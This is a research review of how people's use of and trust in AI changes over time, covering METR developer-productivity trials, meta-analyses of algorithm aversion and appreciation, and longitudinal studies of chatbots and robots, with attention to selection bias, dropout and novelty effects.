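| Developers | Start of trial | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

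Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear saving. There is stronger evidence of a change among the returning developers. Assuming the two estimates are independent, their ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by about 31%, with an interval from roughly 5% to 50%. This calculation is rough because the ten returning developers also contributed to the first estimate and were not a random selection of the 16.

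Even if the change is real, the trials cannot show whether better tools or more practice caused it. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and AI slowed developers who already knew the editor about as much as it slowed the others. Better tools are therefore the more likely cause, but the groups were too small to be sure.

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* questions whether any change is needed to explain different results. Trials of the same treatment usually differ by more than their confidence intervals imply, because each has its own participants and procedures. The analysis takes the typical size of these differences from medical and economic trials and applies it to the 2025 result. Even in the narrowest version of the analysis, a new trial of the same AI tools could find that tasks take anywhere from half as long to about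 2.4 times as long. This is a good reason not to treat 19% as a general fact about AI. But the range is probably too wide for METR's own follow-up, which used much the same procedure and some of the same people. The width also depends heavily on the borrowed figures, because one trial cannot show how much trials differ.

### When nobody wants to be in the comparison group

METR does not trust the new estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers declined to take part because random assignment would have kept them from using AI on half of their tasks. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

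As a simplified example, suppose developers have 100 tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to 50 of them and cuts the other 50 to half an hour. The average time with AI is then 1.25 hours, a saving of 37.5%. Now suppose the developers hold back half of the tasks that AI would speed up. The study includes the 50 tasks that AI doesn't speed up but only 25 that it does, so the average with AI is 1.5 hours and the measured saving is only 25%. Assigning tasks by coin flip cannot correct this, because the developers never submitted the missing tasks. The result is correct for the tasks in the study but too low for the developers' work as a whole.

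Some developers also dropped tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of their no-AI tasks. This is worse because the coin flip no longer ensures that the two groups of tasks are alike. If people abandon the longest and dullest tasks when they cannot use AI, the remaining no-AI tasks will be quicker than average, and AI will look less useful than it is.

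METR concluded that the true saving was probably larger than the estimates, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much larger. Timing the tasks was also a problem, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

Growing reliance on AI was one reason for the reluctance, and METR thinks the drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour was another. Becker and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that heavy AI users might be less likely to join. If reliance keeps growing, this selection bias will too, and a series of identical trials could show a constant benefit while the real benefit rises. This is a practical version of Munger's overlap problem, because people who depend on AI are now common but are missing from the study.

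### Measuring without an AI-free group

METR is considering both paying participants more and running short, intensive experiments that people are more willing to complete. Researchers could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole study. Developers would then no longer choose tasks knowing that each one might be randomly assigned to be done without AI, but even fewer heavy AI users would agree to take part.

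METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster, and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone did the same task, participants could not hold back the tasks best suited to AI.

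This design measures the difference between two AI systems, not the effect of having AI at all. In principle, researchers could compare each new model with the previous one and multiply the results, much as statisticians link price indices from year to year. But they would still need one good comparison between the first model and unaided work, and errors would build up with each model added. A model's advantage may also depend on the task and on its users' experience, both of which would change over time.

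Researchers can also estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing people with the newest AI on tasks such as building a simple JavaScript interpreter, which it estimates would have taken an unaided person 80 hours in 2022. With 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI, testing a new model would cost around $10,000. The weak point is the estimate of unaided time. In the 2025 trial, developers' forecasts for work without AI had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. But people can have a good idea of which tasks take longer and still overestimate every one, which would make AI seem to save more time than it does.

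METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used Claude Code transcripts from January 2026 to estimate that seven of the organisation's technical staff finished AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster. The note treats this as a soft upper bound, partly because people choose to use AI where it helps most. They may also use it for tasks they would never have done by hand, in which case it saves them no time. METR (2026) tried to allow for this in a survey by asking separately how much faster people worked and how much more valuable their output was. The answers are still self-reports, and developers in the 2025 trial were wrong about even the direction of the effect.

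All of these substitutes would be more useful if researchers had recorded how long people take to do standard tasks without AI when it was still easy to recruit people to work without it. METR has published the data from both of its trials, which includes some of those times.

### How often researchers repeat experiments

Researchers in human-computer interaction have rarely repeated each other's work. *Is Once Enough?* (Hornbæk, Sander and colleagues, 2014) reviewed all 891 full papers published from 2008 to 2010 at a leading conference and in three journals. In 28 of them (3%), researchers tried to confirm, extend or generalise someone else's result. The share was about 6.5% among the 429 papers that reported experiments with users.

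Hornbæk and colleagues cite both lower and higher replication rates from other fields: about 1% in psychology and in marketing, but more than 20% in one social psychology journal. Definitions of replication vary too much to rank the fields exactly. Their own count was made long before ChatGPT, so the rate for current chatbot research could be quite different.

How researchers report a replication matters as much as how often they run one. Hornbæk and colleagues found that most replications treated the original result as either confirmed or not confirmed, and rarely compared effect sizes with the original. Reported that way, the effect of conversational style on social presence in the 2026 chatbot study would count as confirmed, but readers would not learn that the effects had generally become smaller.

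## Trust in AI advice across two decades of experiments

Researchers rarely repeat each other's experiments, so most evidence of change comes from comparing different experiments published in different years. This is possible for advice because researchers have been studying since at least the early 2000s whether people prefer advice from a machine or a person. The discussion still centers on the 2015 paper on algorithm aversion and the 2019 paper on algorithm appreciation.

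### Two classics that seem to disagree

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to play an admissions officer at a business school. In the first study, 361 participants used the files of real past students, which included test scores and ratings of essays and interviews, to forecast how well each student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model built from the same kind of data also made forecasts.

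The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the correct answers, another saw the model's forecasts with the correct answers, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, although it was more accurate than they were. This also happened when the task was to rank American states by airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, people who had seen both the model's forecasts and the human ones were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, even though 83% of those who saw both had seen the model do better.

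Mistakes reduced trust in the model more than trust in people. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among participants without practice and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model make forecasts. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among participants without practice and 2.47 among those who had seen their own errors, which were larger than the model's. This second difference could be due to chance.

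Part of the reason may be that people expected far too much. In a repeat of the airline study with 1,036 people, those who had seen no forecasts thought the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. Such expectations could easily change as people gain experience with AI, and someone who already knows that chatbots make things up should be less shocked by an error. Participants also thought they were better than the model at learning from mistakes, which fewer people might believe about today's systems.

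Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured trust differently. Participants made an estimate, received advice, and then made a second estimate. The outcome was

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate),

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. A person who first guesses 140 pounds, is advised 163 and changes the guess to 150 has given the advice a weight of 10/23, or 0.43.

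In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some read that it came from earlier participants and others that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged the earlier participants' guesses. On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people (d = 0.42). The pattern was similar for forecasts of song rankings (37% against 21%) and of whether a stranger would find someone attractive (38% against 26%). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, the researchers on average expected people to rely less on the algorithm's advice.

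Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary online workers who received the algorithm's advice.

The two papers are compatible. Logg's participants never learned how accurate the algorithm was, whereas the aversion in Dietvorst's studies appeared after people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. When Logg and colleagues reused Dietvorst's airline task without showing anyone the model's record, 88% preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, and 66% preferred it to their own. Dietvorst's participants had been roughly indifferent before seeing errors, so the later group favoured the algorithm more. However, one comparison between two online samples is weak evidence of a trend.

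Publication dates also don't reliably show when people gave their answers. In Logg's experiment with the professionals, participants answered questions about events that might happen before the end of 2016, so their answers are about three years older than the paper.

### The pooled results by period

A meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues combines 440 effect sizes from 172 studies in 72 articles. The average effect is d = -0.21 (95% confidence interval -0.29 to -0.14), with negative values indicating aversion. But the true effect varies between studies. The *prediction interval*, which is expected to cover the true effect in a comparable new study, runs from -1.20 to 0.78, or from very strong aversion to strong appreciation.

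Zehnle and colleagues also split the results by publication date and by whether the response was cognitive (judgements, such as how competent the AI is), affective (feelings about the AI) or behavioural (what people do or choose).

| Published | Number of effect sizes | All responses | Judgements | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 14 | -0.33 | -0.51 | -0.09 | -0.71 |
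| 2010–2014 | 29 | -0.47 | -0.40 | -0.72 | none |
| 2015–2019 | 97 | -0.42 | -0.31 | -0.60 | -0.32 |
| 2020 onwards | 300 | -0.12 | 0.02 | -0.17 | -0.19 |

Aversion was no weaker in 2015–2019 than before 2010, but then it fell by 0.30. If we treat the periods as independent, the 95% interval for that drop is about 0.12 to 0.48, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The earlier estimates are less secure because they rest on few studies, especially the pre-2010 estimate, which is based on 14 effect sizes.

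Aversion to AI has recently fallen clearly in people's judgements and feelings, but not in their behaviour. Behavioural aversion went from -0.32 to -0.19, a change of 0.13 with an interval from about -0.20 to 0.46, which includes zero. People in the newer studies rate AI as about as competent as a human but are still somewhat less willing to choose it. Studies of how competent staff think a system is are therefore not a reliable guide for an employer who wants to know whether they will use it.

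The "2020 onwards" category also includes only articles up to 2023, and ChatGPT came out in late November 2022. Because experiments take time to publish, most participants had probably never used a modern chatbot when they took part. If so, the fall in aversion began before chatbots became common, and chatbots cannot have caused most of it. Zehnle and colleagues accept new results for a living version of the dataset, which could eventually include more recent experiments.

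### Will aversion reach zero?

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with 119,358 participants. The average effect was d = -0.150 (interval -0.220 to -0.080), where negative values indicate aversion to AI. The effect rose by an estimated 0.020 per year of publication, which means that aversion is shrinking. These results fit those of Zehnle and colleagues but don't independently confirm them, because both teams drew on much the same literature.

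If the average is -0.150 and keeps rising by 0.020 a year, it will reach zero in 0.150 ÷ 0.020 = 7.5 years. A company might conclude that it only has to wait for customers to trust AI advice.

The forecast is much less precise than it looks. The slope has a standard error of 0.009, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.038 a year. Aversion would disappear in four years at the upper end and in more than 60 at the lower end. The forecast should also start from the typical publication date of the included studies, not from 2025. If that date were 2020, for example, the predicted end of aversion would be 2027 or 2028.

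The slope and the average are also not quite comparable. The slope comes from a model with 22 predictors, including how capable the AI seemed, whether it gave advice or acted by itself, and whether participants were paid for accuracy. It estimates how the effect changes with publication date among studies that are alike in these respects. The average of -0.150 is not adjusted for these predictors, so it will also change if researchers start studying different kinds of AI.

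The biggest problem is the assumption that aversion weakens at a constant rate. At 0.020 a year, it should have weakened by roughly 0.2 between the studies from before 2010 and those from 2015–2019, but in the figures from Zehnle and colleagues it grew by 0.09. Over the next five years or so, it should have weakened by about 0.1, but it weakened by 0.30. A forecaster at the end of 2019 would have had little reason to expect any decline. A forecaster who used only the last two periods would have estimated that aversion was weakening by about 0.06 a year and expected the rest to be gone in two years.

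The data don't show what happens after a sudden fall in aversion like this one. It could stay around -0.12, disappear, turn into appreciation, or return after a widely reported failure.

Even if the average effect were zero, people in many settings could still care whether advice came from an AI. The true effects in the analysis by Zehnle and colleagues have a standard deviation of about 0.5 across studies. If that spread stayed the same and followed a bell curve, about a third of settings would show aversion stronger than -0.2 and another third would show appreciation stronger than 0.2. A hospital or court would therefore still need evidence about its own setting.

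### Capability and personal treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for this spread in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, the analysis of 163 studies that Lu discussed with MIT. They argue that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and consider the task impersonal. The analysis covers 442 effect sizes from 82,078 participants. The average effect was d = 0.27 (appreciation) when both conditions held and d = -0.50 (aversion) otherwise.

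MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating when a painting was made. They are reluctant to use it for diagnosing skin cancer, even though it can match human doctors, because they want someone to consider their own case. People can also view the same system differently, as when a recruiter regards sorting job applications as impersonal work but the applicants take it very personally.

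The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate averages for the four combinations after removing eight outliers.

| | Personal treatment unnecessary | Personal treatment needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | -0.43 |
| AI not seen as more capable | -0.47 | -0.36 |

If these differences are causal, better AI should turn aversion into appreciation for impersonal tasks and make almost no difference for personal ones. The average effect could then change a great deal even if people kept following the same rule. Suppose half of all experiments use impersonal tasks, and the share of tasks in which people consider AI more capable rises from 20% to 80%. The average effect would go from about -0.35 to -0.15, two thirds of the fall in aversion that Zehnle and colleagues found after 2019. The general finding that people are averse to AI would have weakened even though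 the more detailed finding about capability and personal treatment still held.

One weakness in the evidence for the explanation is that coders, rather than participants in the original studies, rated the 93 decision contexts for capability and personal treatment. If people in 2004 and 2022 had very different opinions of AI at the same task, a single rating per context would hide the change. The coders may also have tended to rate AI as more capable at tasks for which they would choose it themselves, which would make part of the result less surprising.

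Logg's attraction experiment doesn't fit the theory well. Romance seems very personal, yet people still gave more weight to the algorithm. This may be because the participants were predicting a stranger's love life rather than their own.

Qin and colleagues tested publication year as a possible influence. Their abstract lists several influences that mattered, such as whether the AI was a physical robot, but does not mention publication year. This omission is not evidence that aversion stayed constant. The articles they analyzed date from 2000 to 2022, so the analysis could not have captured reactions to ChatGPT.

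The abstract reports that aversion was stronger in countries where internet use and higher education are more common. If familiarity with technology simply made people more accepting, we would expect the opposite. Countries differ in many other ways, though, so this finding gives reason to doubt that idea but doesn't refute it.

### Why a trend over publication years is hard to interpret

The trend over the years could reflect greater familiarity, better systems, different tasks or different research methods. All of these changed over the same period, and a regression on publication year captures only their combined effect. Li's slope of 0.020 could come entirely from familiarity. It could also come from better systems adding 0.030 a year while familiarity subtracts 0.010, which would mean that experience makes people more averse to AI advice. More studies of the same kind would make the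 estimate of the combined effect more precise, but they wouldn't show how much each factor contributes.

The second possibility is plausible. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned some people to see an algorithm's forecasts, and this reduced their trust in it. But those people saw only fifteen forecasts, which is very little experience compared with years of chatbot use, and the forecasts were often visibly wrong. Experience with a better system might well increase trust. What people learn from experience depends on the system they use, so familiarity may have no single effect to estimate.

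Li and colleagues adjusted for some features of the systems, but they could use only what the original papers reported. They coded the AI as more capable than humans in 21 of the 287 effect sizes and as unspecified or not more capable in the rest. Participants who read only that advice came from "an algorithm" had to infer the rest from what they knew at the time. Li and colleagues could not examine participants' prior experience with AI and recommend that future studies do so.

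The possible contribution of changes in tasks and methods is easier to estimate. Zehnle and colleagues found aversion of -0.27 when studies compared AI with a human expert, and an effect of 0.01 when the comparison was a non-expert. A shift from expert to non-expert comparisons would therefore make aversion seem to fall, but only 83 of the 440 effect sizes involve non-experts. Even if all 83 were published in 2020 or later, they would make up 28% of that period's results and explain less than 0.08 of the 0.30 fall.

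The same reasoning applies to two other features. Aversion was -0.83 for AI described as robots, but there were only 13 such effect sizes. If all of them came from before 2020, their absence afterwards would explain about 0.06 of the fall. People showed almost no aversion to AI with limited autonomy (-0.05, against -0.28 for highly autonomous AI), and a shift towards such AI could explain at most about 0.07. These figures are rough because they weight every effect size equally and assume that the contributions add up. None of the three changes could have produced the fall alone, but together they would account for about two thirds of it if each had happened as completely as possible.

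More realistic methods probably explain less. Each difference was small and could be due to chance. Aversion was -0.14 in studies that measured real behaviour and -0.23 in the others. It was -0.16 when participants had a financial reason to choose well and -0.22 when they did not. Aversion was slightly stronger in field experiments than in other studies.

Researchers' interests may have changed as well. Once aversion became the accepted view, a study that found appreciation was more surprising and perhaps easier to publish. Li and colleagues found little sign of publication bias overall, but their tests mainly check for missing null results and could miss a change in which findings editors preferred.

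To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers have to give the same advice at the same time to people with different amounts of experience, assign the experience at random, or follow the same people over days or weeks.

### Advice from language models

The preference for humans persists in newer tourism studies. Peng, Sun and Feng (2026), in *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, pooled 286 effect sizes from 46 experiments dated 2019 to 2025 and found a significant overall preference for human providers. People's evaluations of AI were often neutral but did not lead them to choose it, which matches the gap between judgements and behaviour in the earlier data. Findings from hotels and travel may not generalise well to medicine or finance.

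In *Me vs. the machine?*, 283 people indicated whether they would want advice from an AI or a human on ten topics. On a scale where 50 meant no preference and 100 a complete preference for humans, the average was 62.9. People leaned towards AI only on technology, and they wanted human advice most about dating and relationships. The reported effect size, 0.74 in favour of humans, is the average's distance from the middle of the scale divided by the spread of people's averages over the ten topics. Averaging makes that spread smaller, and using the spread of individual answers instead would give about 0.46. Neither number is comparable with a difference between two groups that received advice from different sources, so the large effect size does not show that the downward trend has reversed.

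People who read a language model's writing often prefer it to a human's. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, participants preferred AI-drafted replies to patients' messages over human-drafted ones, whether or not they were told who had written them. They were satisfied with 85.0% of the AI replies and 75.6% of the human ones. In four experiments in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people preferred AI responses to human ones and rated the AI responses as more compassionate.

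These results are compatible with the finding by Reis and colleagues that an AI label lowered people's ratings of medical answers. That study, like the one by Logg and colleagues, changed only the label, whereas the newer studies compared different texts. People can rate a reply lower because it came from an AI and still prefer it because it is better written. As models improve, comparisons of real AI and human advice could therefore show a shift from aversion to appreciation while the penalty for the label stays the same. A meta-analysis that mixes the two kinds of study would show a trend even if people's attitude to AI as a source had not changed.

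People's opinions of an AI can also be a poor guide to how much it influences them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that adapted its advice to the user's situation changed people's decisions, but of eight measures of how they saw the AI, only how much they felt it had influenced them changed clearly. Most of the other effects were probably smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, but they could still have been as large as the whole fall in aversion after 2019, which was only 0.30.

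## Following the same users over time

Researchers often study how experience changes people by comparing heavy and light users at a single point in time. Zhang, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Personality profiles and usage experience are associated with trust and dependence*, surveyed 502 users of text-based AI in China and South Korea and grouped them by personality. Among the more experienced users, those with a "well-adjusted" personality depended on AI the most. Using AI may have made them dependent, or they may have used it more because they found it useful from the start. People who distrusted AI may also have stopped using it before they became experienced. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, but surveying the same people again can show whether they change.

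### What a second measurement adds

When the same people answer twice, their lasting differences from each other cancel out, which makes small changes easier to detect. If researchers ask 100 people about their trust in AI this year and a different 100 next year, the estimated change has a standard error of √(2/100), or about 0.14 standard deviations. If the same 100 people answer both times and their two answers correlate at r = 0.7, the standard error is √(2(1 − r)/100), or about 0.077. With separate groups, researchers would need about 333 people each year to be as precise.

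Dropout can shift a study's average even when no participant changes their mind. If half the participants rate a chatbot 6 out of 7 and the other half rate it 3, the average is 4.5. If everyone who rated it 3 then leaves the study, the average rises to 6. Researchers can avoid this by analysing only the participants who finish, but the result then describes only people who are willing to finish.

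Asking people the same questions repeatedly can also change their answers. Gebellí and Ros (2025), in *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots*, put a patrolling robot in a Spanish healthcare centre for two months and repeatedly tested how well the staff understood it. Gebellí and Ros suspect that some staff treated the test as an exam on which they had to improve. One staff member planned to try things out with the robot at the weekend. A comparison group that answers the same questions without using the technology would reveal such practice effects, but few studies have one.

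Most of these studies are also short. They last days or weeks, whereas many people have now used chatbots for years.

### After a bad forecast

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but their experiments could not show how long the loss lasted. Chacón Hiriart, Kausel and Reyes Torres (2022), in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, asked 401 people to make financial predictions for 18 days, with advice from either a human or an algorithm. When the advice was inaccurate, people used it less if it came from an algorithm. This difference persisted throughout, but it was strong at first and then tended to fade along a logarithmic curve, and people's use of advice stabilized.

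On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of time brings the same amount of change, so as much change happens between days 1 and 2 as between days 8 and 16. Nearly half of the change over 18 days happens by day 4. An experiment with a single session therefore measures people while they are adjusting fastest. Its results can be accurate for their first reaction and still be a poor guide to what they will do two weeks later.

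The average may also hide opposite trends. *Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?* (Chacon, Reyes and Kausel, 2024), by the same team, followed 427 people who predicted exchange rates or maximum temperatures over nine days. Engineers used inaccurate algorithms less and less as the days passed, while non-engineers showed a different trend. Relying less on bad advice is sensible, so the engineers may have been better at noticing the algorithm's poor record. Whether staff get over a system's early errors may therefore depend on who they are and whether the errors have stopped.

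Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, tested what happens when they do stop. Participants played a manager who had to forecast a river's water level and stack sandbags to match, losing 50 tokens for every centimetre of error. In each of ten rounds, they made a forecast, saw advice attributed to either "an algorithm" or "an expert", revised their forecast and learned the true level. Both groups received the same numbers. The advice in the first round was bad, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their initial tokens. The advice in the other nine rounds was good.

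Leffrang and colleagues expected people to reduce their reliance on the algorithm more than on the expert after the first round, but found no sign of this. The change in the weight on advice differed between the groups by 0.007, but only 87 people remained in the analysis, and the 95% interval runs from about -0.26 to 0.28. Since the average weight was 0.36, the experiment could have missed a large penalty.

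Between the second round and the last, the weight on advice rose by 0.28 more in the algorithm group than in the expert group. The interval for this difference (-0.02 to 0.57) includes zero, though after adjusting for participants' initial expectations, the interval barely excludes it. The formula for the weight ignored direction, so a participant who moved away from the advice counted as having used it. This is weak evidence that people came to prefer the algorithm, and all ten rounds took place in one sitting.

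The two teams' results need not conflict. An adviser that makes one mistake and then performs well deserves more trust than one that stays inaccurate. The river participants also saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which may have reassured them that the first forecast was unusual. The river experiment and the 18-day study both predate ChatGPT, so their participants had not yet got used to chatbots' mistakes.

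### Five days with a chatbot

In a larger and more recent experiment, people's opinions of a chatbot improved within a week. For *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked people to discuss relationship problems with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five consecutive days. To study how personalisation affects users, they gave one group's model summaries of earlier conversations and another's a profile based on a survey. A control group's model was given no information about the user. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed all five sessions and passed at least one attention check.

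Most opinions that the researchers measured daily improved, even in the control group. The table shows the estimated change in that group. The last column is based on the assumption that the change was the same size from each session to the next.

| Outcome | Change per session | Cohen's d per session | Change from first to fifth session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | 0.19 | +0.60 |
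| Its perceived competence | +0.14 | 0.15 | +0.56 |
| Its perceived usefulness | +0.14 | 0.12 | +0.56 |
| Depth and intimacy of the conversation, as rated by the user | +0.11 | 0.12 | +0.44 |
| Number of personal disclosures | +0.16 | 0.13 | +0.62 |
| Willingness to take its advice | +0.08 | 0.08 | +0.32 |
| Appropriateness of its responses | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Akbulut and colleagues calculated d from the variation left after their model accounted for differences between people. Their values are therefore larger than if they had divided by the full spread of answers, and are not comparable with the values for algorithm aversion.

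Personalisation made no clear difference to how quickly closeness, competence or usefulness rose, although participants in the personalised groups noticed that the model had information about them. It had more effect on willingness to take advice, which after the first session was 0.34 points lower in the memory group and 0.39 lower in the survey group than in the control group. The memory group's model had no memories to draw on yet, so its instructions to personalise may have made people less willing. Willingness then rose 0.05 points per session faster in the survey group than in the control group, closing about half of the gap by the fifth session. Disclosures also rose faster in the memory group, by about 0.25 per session.

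Across all groups, participants also became more accepting of people seeking advice (by 0.17 points), care (0.45) and friendship (0.47) from chatbots. The largest change, 0.74 points, was in how acceptable they found sharing intimate information with AI. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts, after adjustment for how comfortable they had been at the start. Comfort with asking people had fallen in the control and memory groups, but comfort with asking friends and experts had not fallen in the survey group, perhaps because a model working from a profile seemed less like a person.

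Dropout cannot explain the increase in closeness. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 115 are missing from the analysis. Their scores would have had to fall by more than five points each, from a starting average of about four, to cancel out the average rise among the others.

The effect of taking part is harder to rule out. Everyone used AI, so there was no comparison group that thought about their relationships and filled in the same questionnaires without it. Five days of discussing personal difficulties, with or without AI, might make someone more open, or less keen to discuss them with friends. The researchers found much the same results after adjusting for participants' use of other AI systems, but this does not replace a group that used no AI. The experiment also cannot show whether familiarity led people to rely on bad suggestions, because the researchers tested for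 such reliance only once, after the last session.

Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, included a period without AI. Between March and June 2025, 52 students in Singapore chatted with GPT-4o as a friend for at least five minutes on five evenings in one week and wrote a journal on five evenings in another, in random order. Students rated the AI's empathy at 67.8 out of 100 after the week with AI and 51.6 after the journaling week (d = 0.74). Trust was 3.30 out of 5 after the AI week and 3.25 after journaling, a difference that could easily be due to chance. General attitudes to AI did not differ clearly either.

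These results are compatible with the rise in perceived competence that Akbulut and colleagues found. One item on the trust questionnaire, for example, was whether people could count on AI to be correct all the time. A friendly chat about one's day provides little evidence about that, while relationship advice gives people more to judge. Familiarity can thus make an AI seem kinder without making it seem more reliable, so a study that measures only one can give the wrong impression of the other.

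The student experiment also has weaknesses. Ho and colleagues recruited 86 people and lost 34, mostly because they missed the briefing or did not follow the instructions. They took no measurements before the first week, so the results compare the AI week with the journaling week but do not show how far anyone moved from their starting point. About half the students had the AI week first and may have carried their impressions into the journaling week, which would make the measured differences too small. After chatting with AI, the students also rated it as somewhat more lifelike, and their own self-esteem as slightly lower, than they did after journaling. The study tested about twenty outcomes, so either of these smaller differences could be a fluke.

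### When the novelty wears off

A single-session study measures people's reactions when the novelty effect is strongest. Robot researchers have worried about this for years, since few participants have ever spent time with a robot. According to Gebellí and Ros, *From Characterising Three Years of HRI to Methodology and Reporting Recommendations*, a 2016 review by Baxter, Kennedy and colleagues, found that users interacted with the robot more than once in only 5 of 96 studies. The other 95% could not have detected a novelty effect wearing off. The share of studies with repeated interactions may have risen in the decade since, but the older findings that people still rely on come from that literature.

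Enthusiasm does not always fade when researchers follow people for longer. Gebellí and Ros describe a study that placed 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months and found a *mere-exposure effect*, in which people come to like something more simply because they encounter it repeatedly. In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, Laban, Morrison and colleagues (2025) had people who care for a relative or friend talk online with the robot Pepper ten times over five weeks. Over time, the caregivers disclosed more and found the robot more competent, social and comforting. The result matches an earlier experiment by the same team with people who were not caregivers.

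If novelty had been the main reason for talking to Pepper, the caregivers would probably have disclosed less over time. They may have needed a few sessions to feel at ease, and many had few other chances to talk about themselves. But people who volunteer for ten conversations about their lives are probably more willing than most to talk about themselves, so the result may not apply to someone whose employer installs a robot.

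The staff at the Spanish healthcare centre were closer to that situation. Their overall use of the robot did not decline over the two months, but Gebellí and Ros describe some frequent users as enthusiastic and others as disillusioned, while some staff hardly adopted it. One participant found the robot funny at first and used it because "we have to". People who feel obliged to use a robot can therefore continue using it after losing interest. Staff also sometimes overestimated how well they understood the robot, which Gebellí and Ros suggest may result from long exposure.

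Staff turnover complicated the results. During the study, palliative care patients arrived with staff from another unit who did not know the robot and used it less. New users like these can lower average use even if every existing user uses the robot as much as before. The same thing happens on a much larger scale when millions of new people start using a chatbot.

### Do people change their habits after adopting AI?

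Researchers can use chat logs to see what people do over months without surveying them or paying them to take part. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used such logs to study about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. To find people who were probably new, they left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months. They then compared changes within individuals with changes among all users.

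Copilot use as a whole changed considerably. Simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of the shift occurred because people who joined later behaved differently from those who had joined earlier, rather than because individuals learned to give the chatbot harder work. Individuals' messages became 6% to 10% more complex, as measured by sentence length, which was about a third of the corresponding changes in the population.

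Suppose 100 users write 10-word sentences, and 100 newcomers join who write 15-word sentences. The average rises to 12.5 words although nobody has changed. If reactions to AI advice work the same way, a survey could show trust rising every year while each person's trust stays the same. Researchers could then update an old result by reweighting it to match the current mix of users.

Even in their first conversations, heavy users also wrote more complex messages than light users and did more professional work with the chatbot. The differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. Some of the apparent benefit of experience in the detection experiments may therefore come from differences between people that existed before they gained the experience.

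The evidence for stable habits has limits. The averages would not show changes that went in opposite directions for different people, and six months with one product in 2024 may not be typical. Hicke and Tomlinson also used a language model to judge whether users had completed their tasks. This was hard even for humans, and two annotators agreed on only 62% of the conversations they checked.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found stable habits in different data, about 140,000 conversations from 7,955 users of WildChat. This service gave people free access to GPT models if they agreed to share their chats. The researchers separated what users asked for from how they phrased it, and counted how many distinct types of each a person had used after i conversations. Among long-term users, the averages closely followed these curves:

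types of request ≈ 0.645i + 0.898

types of phrasing ≈ 1.004 ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

The curves show about four types of request and two types of phrasing after five conversations. After twenty, they show nearly fourteen types of request but only three or four of phrasing. People kept bringing new tasks but asked in the same few ways. Each person settled into their own style, so people did not converge on one best style.

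Users' early wording predicted their later wording. Those who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues still found a strong association after accounting for differences between users, such as some people being more polite. But users chose their own first phrases, so the logs are not proof that early choices caused the later ones.

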